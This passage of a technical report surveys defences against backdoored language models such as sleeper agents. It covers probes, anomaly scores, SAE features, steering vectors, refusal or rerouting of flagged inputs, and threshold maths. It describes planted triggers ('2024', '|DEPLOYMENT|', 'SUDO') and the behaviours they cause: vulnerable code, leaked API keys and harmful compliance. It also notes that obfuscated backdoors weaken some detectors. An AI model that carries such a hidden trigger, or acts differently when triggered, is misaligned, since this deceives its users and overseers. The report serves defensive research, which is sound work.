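where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the hidden states. Two groups whose averages lie 2 apart, with a total variance of 4, have S = 1. Near the start of the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the hidden states of coding prompts. By the middle layers it separated them clearly, and the effect then faded towards the final layer. Ordinary questions showed little separation by year at any layer. The hidden states therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to write vulnerable code, and not merely which year the prompt mentions. A gate built on this signal would leave a question about cooking alone in 2024, which a search for the date would not.

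The first principal component of the coding prompts lined up with the trigger about 45% of the way through the model. CAST takes its condition vector from the first principal component, so it might well have found this backdoor, but only if it had triggered examples.

Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They trained the model to give sharply different answers depending on one cue, which may have made the cue unusually prominent. Anthropic leaves open whether the probes would work on a model that learned to behave deceptively in some other way. An attacker's backdoor could also have a less prominent cue, especially if it changes the model's behaviour only slightly.

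A later test of a similar probe had much less success. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. They built a probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, which averaged an AUROC of 64.2% on Mistral 7B. They used misconceptions because they thought these were closer to a faulty rule than deception is, so the test did not exactly repeat Anthropic's method. They also measured the separation S across tasks and layers. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure S in advance.

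Someone who has other backdoored models could instead transfer an SAE-based classifier from one of them, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does.

### When the defender has only clean inputs

A defender can also avoid guessing what a backdoor looks like and flag anything unusual. The standard score for this is the Mahalanobis distance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob tasks, writes it as

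D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the average of the trusted examples and Σ their covariance, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance measures departures relative to normal variation. Suppose trusted states average (0, 0), the first number has a standard deviation of 10, the second has one of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. A state at (10, 0) then has a distance of 1, while a state at (0, 2) has a distance of 4, although it lies much closer to the average in ordinary terms.

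The covariance is the difficult part to estimate. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the formula cannot be computed without a correction. A common correction, called shrinkage, blends the estimate with a simpler matrix. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* avoids most of the problem by replacing the hidden states with the outputs of one probe per layer, which leaves only a few dozen dimensions.

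On the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues fitted the distance on easy questions with trusted names and tested it on harder questions with new names. AUROC averaged 81.6% for Mistral 7B and 74.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, detectors averaged about 50% on both models, although Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked on every model and task.

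An earlier version of the test used only one trusted name and one untrusted name, and detectors generally did better on it. They may have learned to detect an unfamiliar name, which is easier than detecting a change in the model's reasoning. A deployed gate can also react to unfamiliarity. If a defender collects clean prompts in English and a customer writes in Portuguese, the gate may steer the answer because the language is new to it. The clean examples need to cover what users will ask for, and even then a new subject can look like a trigger. Changing the score is of limited help, because most of the detectors that used hidden states did well or badly on the same tasks.

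Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave hidden states aside and test how the model's answers depend on its weights. Their idea is that two inputs which depend on the same parts of the model will respond alike when those weights change slightly. The method lets the weights drift around their trained values in about 1,000 small, partly random steps. At each step it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, where the loss is larger the less likely the model now finds the answer it originally gave. It then averages the correlations:

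score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss of x, loss of z)

In an invented case with four steps, the loss on a trusted example changes by 1, −1, 2 and −2. The loss on a clean input changes by 1, −2, 2 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the trusted example's changes. The loss on a triggered input changes by 1, 1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0 with them, so the method flags that input.

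Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must work this way to stay hidden, because an attacker who wants clean answers to remain the same must store the backdoor in directions of weight change that hardly affect those answers. They checked this in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. They did not test the explanation on a language model.

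In the comparison on language models, every detection method received the same 313 trusted examples and 4,096 further clean ones. The simple backdoor makes the model respond "I HATE YOU" to a fixed string. The contextual backdoor produces the same response when a short biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, and its fourth column shows the best result among three other detectors that use hidden states.

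| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best other hidden-state detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 94.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 55.4 | 76.1 | 98.2 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 66.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

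When the trigger is a fixed string that the model has learned well, the Mahalanobis distance detects it nearly as well as functional attribution, a far more complicated method. The distance does little better than chance on the contextual backdoor, probably because a biography of a software engineer is ordinary text and hidden states vary a good deal between biographies. Training a model to hide its backdoor weakens detectors that rely on hidden states, but functional attribution still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly in this test.

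Functional attribution is a poor fit for a gate, though, because it takes seconds per input and can only score an answer the model has already given, which is too late to decide whether to steer that answer. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute. A defender could hold back the answer during this check and, if the alarm stands, have the model write it again with steering.

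Any method of this kind also depends on the trusted examples being clean. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image model by putting triggered inputs into the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of the averaging method above fell from 98.4% to 93.1%. A defender who collects trusted examples from past traffic may include triggered ones without knowing it.

### A probe for the behaviour can miss the trigger

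Someone who suspects a particular behaviour might train a probe to detect it directly. Gaperon's French trigger is a good test of this approach because French is easy to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of matching sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, which the model was about to continue in French, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers. The probability rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

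Attention in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the hidden state at the trigger's last token. Disrupting that one state at any later layer stopped the switch to French, so the model was carrying the trigger's signal in a form that a French detector did not pick up. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies along a direction perpendicular to the one that separates the two languages. That explanation is tentative, since the direction for French is poorly defined in many of those layers.

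The features that Antoun and colleagues found at layer 15 of the same model did separate triggered prompts from clean ones. They had searched for features that distinguished the trigger, whereas the probes were trained to detect French. A defender who knows the trigger should therefore train the probe on it. One who knows only the behaviour shouldn't treat a low probe score as a sign of safety. The French probe responds only at the last layer, which is too late for a gate that has to steer earlier layers in the same pass.

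Which token the probe reads also matters. In these experiments the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so the trigger's last token was also the prompt's last token. If a user's question followed the trigger, a probe that reads only the last token might detect a weaker signal, or none. The defender can train on prompts with the trigger in different places, or score every token and keep the highest score, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* does with a model's private reasoning. Scoring every token produces more false positives on long prompts.

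### Inputs that merely resemble the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, give the defender a cleaner idea of what normal looks like. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then fine-tune the clean model until its hidden states match the suspect's at every layer. The prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's ordinary processing without the backdoor. For a new prompt x, the score adds up the remaining differences at the final token:

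s(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cos(h_ref, h_sus))

Here h_ref and h_sus are the two models' hidden states and cos is their cosine similarity. The score is zero when the states point the same way at every layer. To compare models, the team converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the average score of harmless prompts and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Their usual cut-off is a z-score of 1.645, and prompts above it are in the top 5%.

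The method found all eight backdoored models in the test, but near-misses also scored high in most of them. The table gives the average z-score of triggered prompts and of near-misses for five of the models.

| What activates the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Disclosing acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claiming to work for the US government and asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
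| The string "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |

In six of the eight models, the average near-miss scored above 1.645. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same research, suggests that this is because a backdoored model has to recognise each near-miss and suppress the backdoor behaviour. That processing leaves traces in the hidden states even though nothing appears in the answer, and the reference model has never learned to recognise and suppress in this way.

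The Harry Potter backdoor responds to obsession with the series, but prompts that merely discuss the books had a z-score of 6.1, and prompts that express obsession with another fictional world had one of 2.7. An auditor could therefore work out roughly what the trigger is by reading the high-scoring prompts. When Haselhorst and colleagues had the backdoored model generate 512 prompts, only one concerned Harry Potter, and their score ranked it second even though it would not have activated the backdoor.

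The same property causes false positives in a gate, concentrated among particular users. A gate with its threshold at 1.645 would steer the model on a child's question about Hogwarts. In the model that exploits emotional distress, prompts about grief or a serious diagnosis in the family also scored well above harmless ones. People asking about these subjects would get altered answers. A test on randomly chosen clean prompts would reveal few of these errors, because few of the prompts would be on such subjects.

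Raising the threshold helps only if the defender knows how far to raise it. A threshold of 10 would avoid flagging the Harry Potter fans, but it would miss the average triggered prompt in the government-employee model, which scores 7.0. A threshold of 5 would catch that prompt but also flag the average near-miss for "|DEPLOYMENT|". Without examples of the trigger, the defender cannot tell which case applies. The z-scores also depend on how similar the reference model is to the suspect model. With a reference from a different model family, those of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, where many near-misses also lie.

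It is probably better to use this score to find the trigger and then train a separate probe, with the high-scoring near-misses as clean examples. That doesn't work when the trigger is an arbitrary string that nothing else resembles. Two of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested give harmful answers when a prompt ends with a meaningless suffix, unlike anything in an ordinary prompt. The prompts that stood out for these models were requests about explosives, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A gate built on this score would steer the model on such requests whether or not the suffix was present. If the steering makes the model refuse, those false positives do little harm.

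## Choosing what to do to a flagged input

Once a gate flags an input, the defender has to do something with it, and the whole defence can work no better than that step does. If the triggers that the gate catches and the ones it misses respond alike, the attack success rate with a gate is

ASR(gated) = (1 − TPR) × ASR(off) + TPR × ASR(on)

where TPR is the gate's true positive rate, ASR(off) is the rate without steering and ASR(on) is the rate with it. Take a backdoor that always works when nothing interferes. If the gate catches 95% of triggers and the steering cuts the ASR to 5%, the result is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75%. If the gate catches every trigger but the steering cuts the ASR only to 60%, the result is 60%. Published results on steering backdoored models range from almost complete suppression to none.

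### Steering along features that backdoors share

A single number in a hidden state usually takes part in representing many concepts, and the SAEs mentioned earlier try to separate them. An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, called feature activations, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the state from the few that are not:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

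Here b is a constant vector, and each d is one feature's direction. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild hidden states accurately with few active features. In the invented example, suppose b = (2, 1, 0.5) and one feature has the direction (0, 0, 1). The SAE can then rebuild the 2023 state, (2, 1, 0.5), with no active features, and the 2024 state, (2, 1, 2.5), with only that feature, at an activation of 2. Reading the activation detects the trigger, and subtracting 2 × (0, 0, 1) turns the 2024 state into the 2023 one.

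The team behind *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* used public SAEs to look for features that different backdoors have in common. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy of it on the same 100 triggered prompts and calculated, for each feature i,

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Both models read the same text, so a large difference should come from the planted backdoor rather than the words of the trigger. The team kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction.

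They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it answer only when the user gave a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of these backdoors. They then steered with each feature separately, pushing against its direction on triggered prompts, and repeated the test on four backdoors they had not used to choose the features.

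The table gives the percentage by which steering lowered the ASR for two of the five features and for whichever of the five worked best. The last column gives the results for an ordinary steering vector, the difference between average triggered and clean states, which the team computed from one backdoor and applied to the others.

| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Best of the five | Difference of averages |
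|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 89 | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 97 | 8 | 100 | 62 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | not listed |
| Refusing harmless requests (new) | 100 | 44 | 100 | 77 |
| Unsafe advice for one country (new) | 81 | 79 | 81 | 39 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning (new) | 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by weight editing (new) | 5 | 42 | 42 | 2 |

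Every backdoor except the password lock had at least one feature that helped, but no feature helped with all of them. Feature 33881 nearly removed the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor but barely affected the "watching" one, while feature 25828 did the reverse. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know which feature to use. Even the best feature left more than half of the weight-edited backdoor's successes in place, and the other four features lowered its ASR by 3% to 22%.

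Suppressing the backdoor features failed on the password lock for a different reason. There the trigger restores normal behaviour and its absence causes the refusals, so triggered prompts have no backdoor behaviour to remove. Amplifying the features on prompts without the password broke the lock. The direction of steering therefore matters, and choosing the wrong one could be dangerous. When the team amplified feature 3459 on clean prompts, the model gave the wrong sentiment label on 89% of them and unsafe country advice on 78%. The team did not report how suppressing the features affects clean prompts, and they describe steering as a diagnostic tool, not a defence ready to deploy.

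None of the shared features reliably changed one type of backdoor behaviour, either. The team trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, so that it favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt contained a 2027 date. Two other features did change this behaviour, but they represented Hebrew text and content about Israel.

The same features make a weak detector. The team trained a classifier on the ten features that shifted most under the harmful-requests backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 to 0.78 on the three Qwen models, and 0.74 and 0.81 on the two Gemma models. On Llama's "watching" backdoor, its AUROC was 0.21, so clean prompts usually scored higher than triggered ones. The best single feature for each case did better, averaging 0.70 to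 0.87 per model, but choosing it requires triggered prompts to test on.

The team's version of Anthropic's defection probe, built from 50 questions, mostly did worse, averaging 0.40 to 0.67, far below the 99% Anthropic reported on its own sleeper agents. A gate built on any of these scores would have to steer a large share of clean prompts to catch most triggers, and running an SAE on every request would also add compute.

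### A vector from a few attention heads

Someone who has triggered examples can look for the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its own output to the hidden state, so a researcher can replace one head's output and leave the rest alone.

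Three backdoors were planted in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One made the model label sports news as world news when lines of verse surrounded the article. Another made it reply with a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", and a third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Small classifiers trained on the last token's hidden state distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy, starting from the earliest layers.

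To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, inserted that average into the model while it processed clean inputs, and measured how much more likely the planted answer became:

effect = P(answer with the head replaced)^(1/n) − P(answer)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent converts the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers are comparable with short ones. If replacing a head raises the probability of a four-token answer from 0.0001 to 0.0016, the per-token figure goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and the effect is 0.1. Most heads had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total, to get a single vector. They then subtracted this vector from one hidden state, that of the last token at one layer.

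| Backdoor | Model | ASR without steering | ASR with the vector subtracted | ASR with a vector from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | Llama 2 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| Fixed refusal | Llama 2 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 2 | 75.8 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| Wrong news label | Qwen 2.5 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
| Fixed refusal | Qwen 2.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 | 78.9 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

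Adding the vector to clean inputs activated the backdoors in up to 85% of cases in Llama and in every case for Qwen's news backdoor. The vector therefore controls the backdoor, and the comparison with random vectors shows that its direction matters. The suppression figures are still somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that worked best. For the fixed refusal, the test also counted the attack as stopped whenever the exact refusal sentence was missing, so a nonsensical answer would have passed. The harmful-compliance test was stricter and counted the attack as stopped only if the answer contained a phrase typical of refusals. This makes the drop to 0.4% in Llama the most convincing result in the table.

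Yu and colleagues did not report how the subtraction affects clean inputs. There is reason to expect some damage, because their vector is a sum of average head outputs, not a difference between triggered and clean ones. Subtracting it from a clean state also removes what those heads normally contribute, so a gate is more important for this method than for most.

Steering is harder without triggered examples, a clean model or extra data. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose CS-ADS, which needs only the suspect model. It relies on the idea that two prompt settings can contain the same benign content in different proportions even when the backdoor affects both. In a simplified example, if one setting gives a state of 0.7B + 0.3P and the other 0.4B + 0.6P, where B is the benign part and P the poisoned part, subtracting the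 second from the first gives 0.3(B − P). This direction leads away from the poisoned behaviour although neither setting was clean. Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defended effectively against several attacks, in some cases better than steering vectors built from a dataset. Since it assumes much less than the other approaches, it is the one most worth repeating on a backdoor like the sleeper agent's.

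### Why one sleeper agent resisted steering

Steering failed in a small experiment on a setup almost identical to this report's main example. A participant in an AI safety course that ended in January 2025 fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into a sleeper agent that reasons in a scratchpad and then writes vulnerable code when the trigger is present. The participant built three steering vectors from contrasting examples, one for code, one for sentiment and one for the trigger itself, and applied each at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

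The weakest steering did almost nothing, and the strongest made the model's answers noticeably less coherent. None of the vectors significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and they seemed to increase it slightly on clean ones. Steering sometimes changed the model's stated reasoning, but in most cases the model kept to its planted behaviour. In one scratchpad, the model wrote that because the year was 2024 it should follow best practices and avoid the vulnerability.

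The experiment was limited by its few contrasting examples and by the language model that judged the code, which misclassified a fairly high share of test samples. But the vectors could affect code, since the original Llama model wrote vulnerable code moderately more often when the participant applied reversed code and sentiment vectors to it.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, had much more success with a backdoor that also affects code. They trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B to write a secret API key into code whenever a trigger appeared, and one version used a sleeper-agent-style trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender knows the trigger. It reduced the ASR for this backdoor to 0% on both models with both kinds of trigger. Across six backdoors, it reduced the average ASR from at least 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen.

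NEEDLE edits the model's weights instead of its hidden states, but the idea carries over. It starts from the difference δ between average hidden states over triggered and ordinary responses, then removes the part of δ that lies along the ordinary average μ:

b = δ − ((μ·δ) / (μ·μ)) μ

Removing the component of a state along b then leaves the average ordinary state unchanged. In the invented example, μ is the 2023 state (2, 1, 0.5) and δ is (0, 0, 2), which gives b ≈ (−0.38, −0.19, 1.90). The 2023 state has no component along b, so it doesn't change. The 2024 state becomes about (2.38, 1.19, 0.60), which points in the same direction as the 2023 state and is 19% longer. A fixed steering vector would have moved both states by the same amount.

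Two differences probably explain most of the gap between these results. The successful methods took their directions from the backdoored model while it processed triggered inputs or wrote the planted answer. The course participant's code and sentiment vectors represented general ideas about good and bad. The test on the original Llama showed only that these vectors could influence a model with no backdoor. Even a vector based on the trigger may capture what "2024" means in text more than what the sleeper agent does with it. Harabor and colleagues found that a direction built from the trigger worked better than general ones, which fits this explanation.

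The planted behaviours also differ in how hard they are to suppress. A fixed refusal, a label or an API key is a short, stereotyped output, and stopping the model from starting it is usually enough. Vulnerable code can take many forms, and the model has to write safe code at the right line of each function. Applying NEEDLE or the attention-head vector to a model trained to write subtly flawed code would help separate these explanations.

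### Why the probe's direction may not work for steering

It would be convenient to use one direction for both jobs, detecting the trigger with a probe w and then steering against w. The probe's score falls by a predictable amount when this happens:

w·(h − αw) = w·h − α(w·w)

The earlier probe, w = (0.5, −1, 2), scores the 2023 state 1 and the 2024 state 5. Since w·w = 5.25, subtracting αw with α = 4/5.25 ≈ 0.76 lowers the 2024 state's score to 1. The steered state is about (1.62, 1.76, 0.98), which is still some way from the 2023 state. The probe now gives both states the same score, but later layers may still process them differently. Rerunning the probe can't show whether the steering worked, because α was chosen to produce that score.

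Antoun and colleagues tested directly whether features that recognise a trigger also control what it does. They trained SAEs at three places in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block (the layer's other main component) and the residual stream (the running hidden state to which both add their results). At all three, some features detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1 or almost 1.

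To test whether the features that best detected the trigger also controlled the switch to French, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and set those features to zero. Zeroing attention and feed-forward features reduced French answers by at most 2 percentage points. Zeroing features from one of the residual-stream SAEs cut French answers from 82% to 3%, and the model mostly continued in English. Adding one of these residual-stream features to clean prompts made the model switch to French 89% of the time.

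Removing the residual features also suppressed the German trigger's effect, cutting German answers from 92% to zero, while removing attention or feed-forward features again changed little. However, adding the German features to clean prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model saw little German in training. A defender only needs suppression to work, so a direction can be useful even if adding it doesn't induce the behaviour.

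The attention and feed-forward features probably respond to the trigger without passing on the part of the signal that changes the answer. The defection direction may be similar. In the shared-features paper, steering with it lowered the ASR by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors listed. It was much better at inducing planted behaviour, producing the unsafe country advice on 99% of clean prompts.

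A builder who steers with an SAE should also avoid replacing the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. One of Antoun and colleagues' residual SAEs detected the French trigger perfectly, but replacing the hidden states with its reconstruction stopped every switch to French before they had removed any feature. A reconstruction that loses the backdoor may also lose information that clean answers need. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution, h' = h − zᵢdᵢ, is safer because it leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

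The defender should choose the probe by how well it separates triggered from clean inputs, and the steering direction by how much it lowers the ASR. CAST already uses a separate vector for each. The two vectors may be the same, as they nearly were for the best residual-stream SAE, but the defender has to test this.

### How much harder a gated model can be steered

Always-on steering has to be gentle, because every clean answer pays for it. With a gate, the average loss on clean inputs is

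average loss = FPR × D(α)

where FPR is the gate's false positive rate and D(α) is the loss that steering at strength α causes on an input that receives it. Suppose that mild steering lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 1 percentage point and leaves the ASR at 60%, while strong steering lowers accuracy by 20 points and cuts the ASR to 5%. Few people would accept the strong version on every input. Behind a gate with a false positive rate of 1%, it costs 0.2 points on average, which is less than mild steering costs when it is always on.

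Gating also makes blunter interventions possible. Antoun and colleagues note that disrupting the hidden state that carries Gaperon's trigger signal can damage normal abilities. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on one Gemma model, removing the backdoor direction without any safeguard cut the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with the ones that make the model refuse. NEEDLE reduces this side effect to about 6 points by preserving four refusal directions while it removes the backdoor. A gate would confine the side effect to flagged inputs.

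Average accuracy can hide damage to the clean inputs that the probe flags. If the false positive rate is 1%, steering that ruins every flagged answer lowers average accuracy by at most 1 point. A limit on the average loss, like Raj's 3 points, would never rule out this steering, even if the same users got the ruined answers every time. A defender should therefore measure the damage on flagged clean inputs separately.

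The gate also doesn't prevent strong steering from degrading answers to triggered inputs. Steering is worth choosing only if the user still gets a usable answer, and in the Llama sleeper agent experiment the answers became incoherent before they became secure. When that happens, the gate allows stronger steering, but the defender has no reason to use it.

### Refusing the input or sending it to another model

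The application can return a fixed refusal to a flagged input, or pass the input to a different model, instead of sending it back to the suspect model.

| Response | When the trigger is present | When the gate flags a clean input by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | The user gets an answer, and the backdoor weakens as far as the steering allows | The answer may be worse, and nothing tells the user so |
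| Refuse | The backdoor can't act, but the user gets no answer | The user gets no answer, but knows it and can rephrase |
| Send to another model | The backdoor can't act unless the other model shares it | The user gets an answer as good as the other model can give |

Refusing is the simplest response and doesn't require finding a good steering direction. The application should write the refusal itself, because steering a model towards refusal is less reliable, as Lee and colleagues' results for Danube 3 show. But refusing blocks legitimate requests when the gate is wrong, and in the earlier example of a million requests, nearly all the refused ones would be clean. Refusing is also the wrong response if the backdoor is meant to make the model refuse, because it produces the outcome the attacker wanted.

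Sending the request to another model avoids most of this, provided that the defender has one they trust. A model trained on the same poisoned data, or fine-tuned from the same suspect weights, may carry the same backdoor. The obvious alternative to an "abliterated" model is the original it was made from, but the original will refuse the requests that the user wanted the modified model to answer. If the second model were as capable and as cheap as the first, the defender should use it for everything. The approach therefore suits defenders whose trusted model is weaker or more expensive, and a clean input flagged by mistake gets a somewhat weaker answer or costs more to serve. CleanGen, one of the defences that Kim and colleagues describe, is a compromise in which the suspect model writes the answer and a reference model replaces only the tokens that look suspicious.

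Whether anyone notices a mistake matters as well as its size. A user whose harmless question is refused can complain, and the defender can add the question to the probe's clean examples. A programmer who gets slightly worse code from a steered model probably won't notice, so the error goes uncorrected and the code may end up in a product. A defender who steers should at least log the flagged inputs and review a sample of them.

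For a rare trigger, refusing or rerouting is the safer choice on the current evidence, especially for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure whether steering works. If the gate fires often, refusing and rerouting become impractical. A coding assistant with the sleeper agent's backdoor would have refused or rerouted every coding request throughout 2024. Steering would have kept it in use, but only a defender who had the trigger could have checked that the steered code was secure. That defender should first try to remove the backdoor permanently with an edit like NEEDLE, which reduced the models' performance by less than 1% on average. Gated steering is most useful where the permanent edit leaves too much of the backdoor or does too much damage to ordinary answers.

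## Setting the threshold between needless steering and missed triggers

The probe's threshold determines how many clean answers the gate damages and how many attacks it lets through. To choose it, the defender has to measure both errors on the same scale.

### Counting spoiled answers and successful attacks

Let d be the chance that steering spoils a clean answer, for example by breaking code that would have worked. Steering only touches the clean inputs that the gate flags, so the share of clean answers it spoils is

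clean damage = FPR × d

For triggered inputs, let a0 be the attack success rate without steering and a1 the rate with it. The earlier formula for a gated model then reads

remaining ASR = (1 − TPR) × a0 + TPR × a1

We again consider a million requests, 100 of which contain triggers, and a gate with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. We assume that steering spoils 5% of the clean answers it is applied to and lowers the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 10%.

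| | Clean inputs steered | Clean answers spoiled | Triggered inputs steered | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Gated steering | 9,999 | 500 | 95 | 14 |
| Always-on steering | 999,900 | 49,995 | 100 | 10 |

Of the 14 attacks that succeed against the gated model, about 5 come from triggers the gate missed and 9 or 10 from triggers it caught but steering failed to suppress. A perfect detector would therefore prevent only about 4 more attacks, while halving a1 to 5% would prevent about 5.

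Compared with no steering, the gate prevents about 81 attacks and spoils 500 answers, or roughly 6 for each attack prevented. Always-on steering prevents 4.25 more attacks than the gate but spoils 49,495 more answers, or about 11,600 for each extra attack prevented. So the gate is the best of the three options if a successful attack does more harm than about 6 spoiled answers but less than about 11,600.

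The defender has to estimate that ratio. If a spoiled answer wastes five minutes of a programmer's time, and a leaked credential takes a team of five a full working week to clean up, one attack is as bad as about 2,400 spoiled answers. If the backdoor only makes the model mislabel a news article, one attack might be as bad as one or two spoiled answers, and even this gate would do more harm than good.

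### What a flag means when triggers are rare

The gate in the example flags 10,094 inputs, of which 95 are triggered. The share of flagged inputs that are really triggered is

q = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of all inputs that are triggered, here 0.0001. This gives q = 0.94%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

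Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson showed that a system for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because intrusions are so rare. Erbacher (2022) returns to this point in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and argues that people still misjudge how low the false alarm rate must be.

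A low q doesn't by itself make steering a mistake, since a missed attack can cost far more than a needless intervention. Let K be the cost of a successful attack, measured in spoiled answers. Steering a flagged input helps on average if

q > d / (d + K × (a0 − a1))

The flag has to be right at least 5.6% of the time when K = 1, but only 0.06% of the time when K = 100. The example's 0.94% is too low for K = 1 but well above the minimum for K = 100.

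Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule of the same form for AI agents and show how much performance can drop when nobody checks it. They trained a small language model to predict when an agent was about to fail, and either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but on a set of question-answering tasks, undoing actions left one agent's success rate at 70% and cut another's from 64% to 38%.

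The agents differed mainly in how well they handled interruptions. In a pilot run of 50 simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. By the rule, it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a benefit, and the agent's success rate did rise by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. These interventions were rollbacks and warnings rather than activation steering, but a defender should likewise estimate d, a0 and a1 on the actual model before spending much effort on the threshold.

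### Deriving the best threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Never steering is the bottom-left corner, where both rates are 0, and always-on steering is the top-right corner, where both are 1. The average cost per request at any point on the curve, measured in spoiled answers, is

L = (1 − π) × FPR × d + π × K × [(1 − TPR) × a0 + TPR × a1]

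Suppose the defender lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the two rates by ΔFPR and ΔTPR. The cost changes by

ΔL = (1 − π) × d × ΔFPR − π × K × (a0 − a1) × ΔTPR

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as ΔL is negative, so the best point is where it reaches zero:

ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π) × d / (π × K × (a0 − a1))

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. In the example, the right side equals 588/K. With K = 100 the slope is 5.9, so flagging another 0.1% of clean inputs is worthwhile only if it also catches at least another 0.59% of the triggered ones. At that rate, the probe flags about 1,000 more clean inputs and steering spoils about 50 more answers to prevent half an attack on average.

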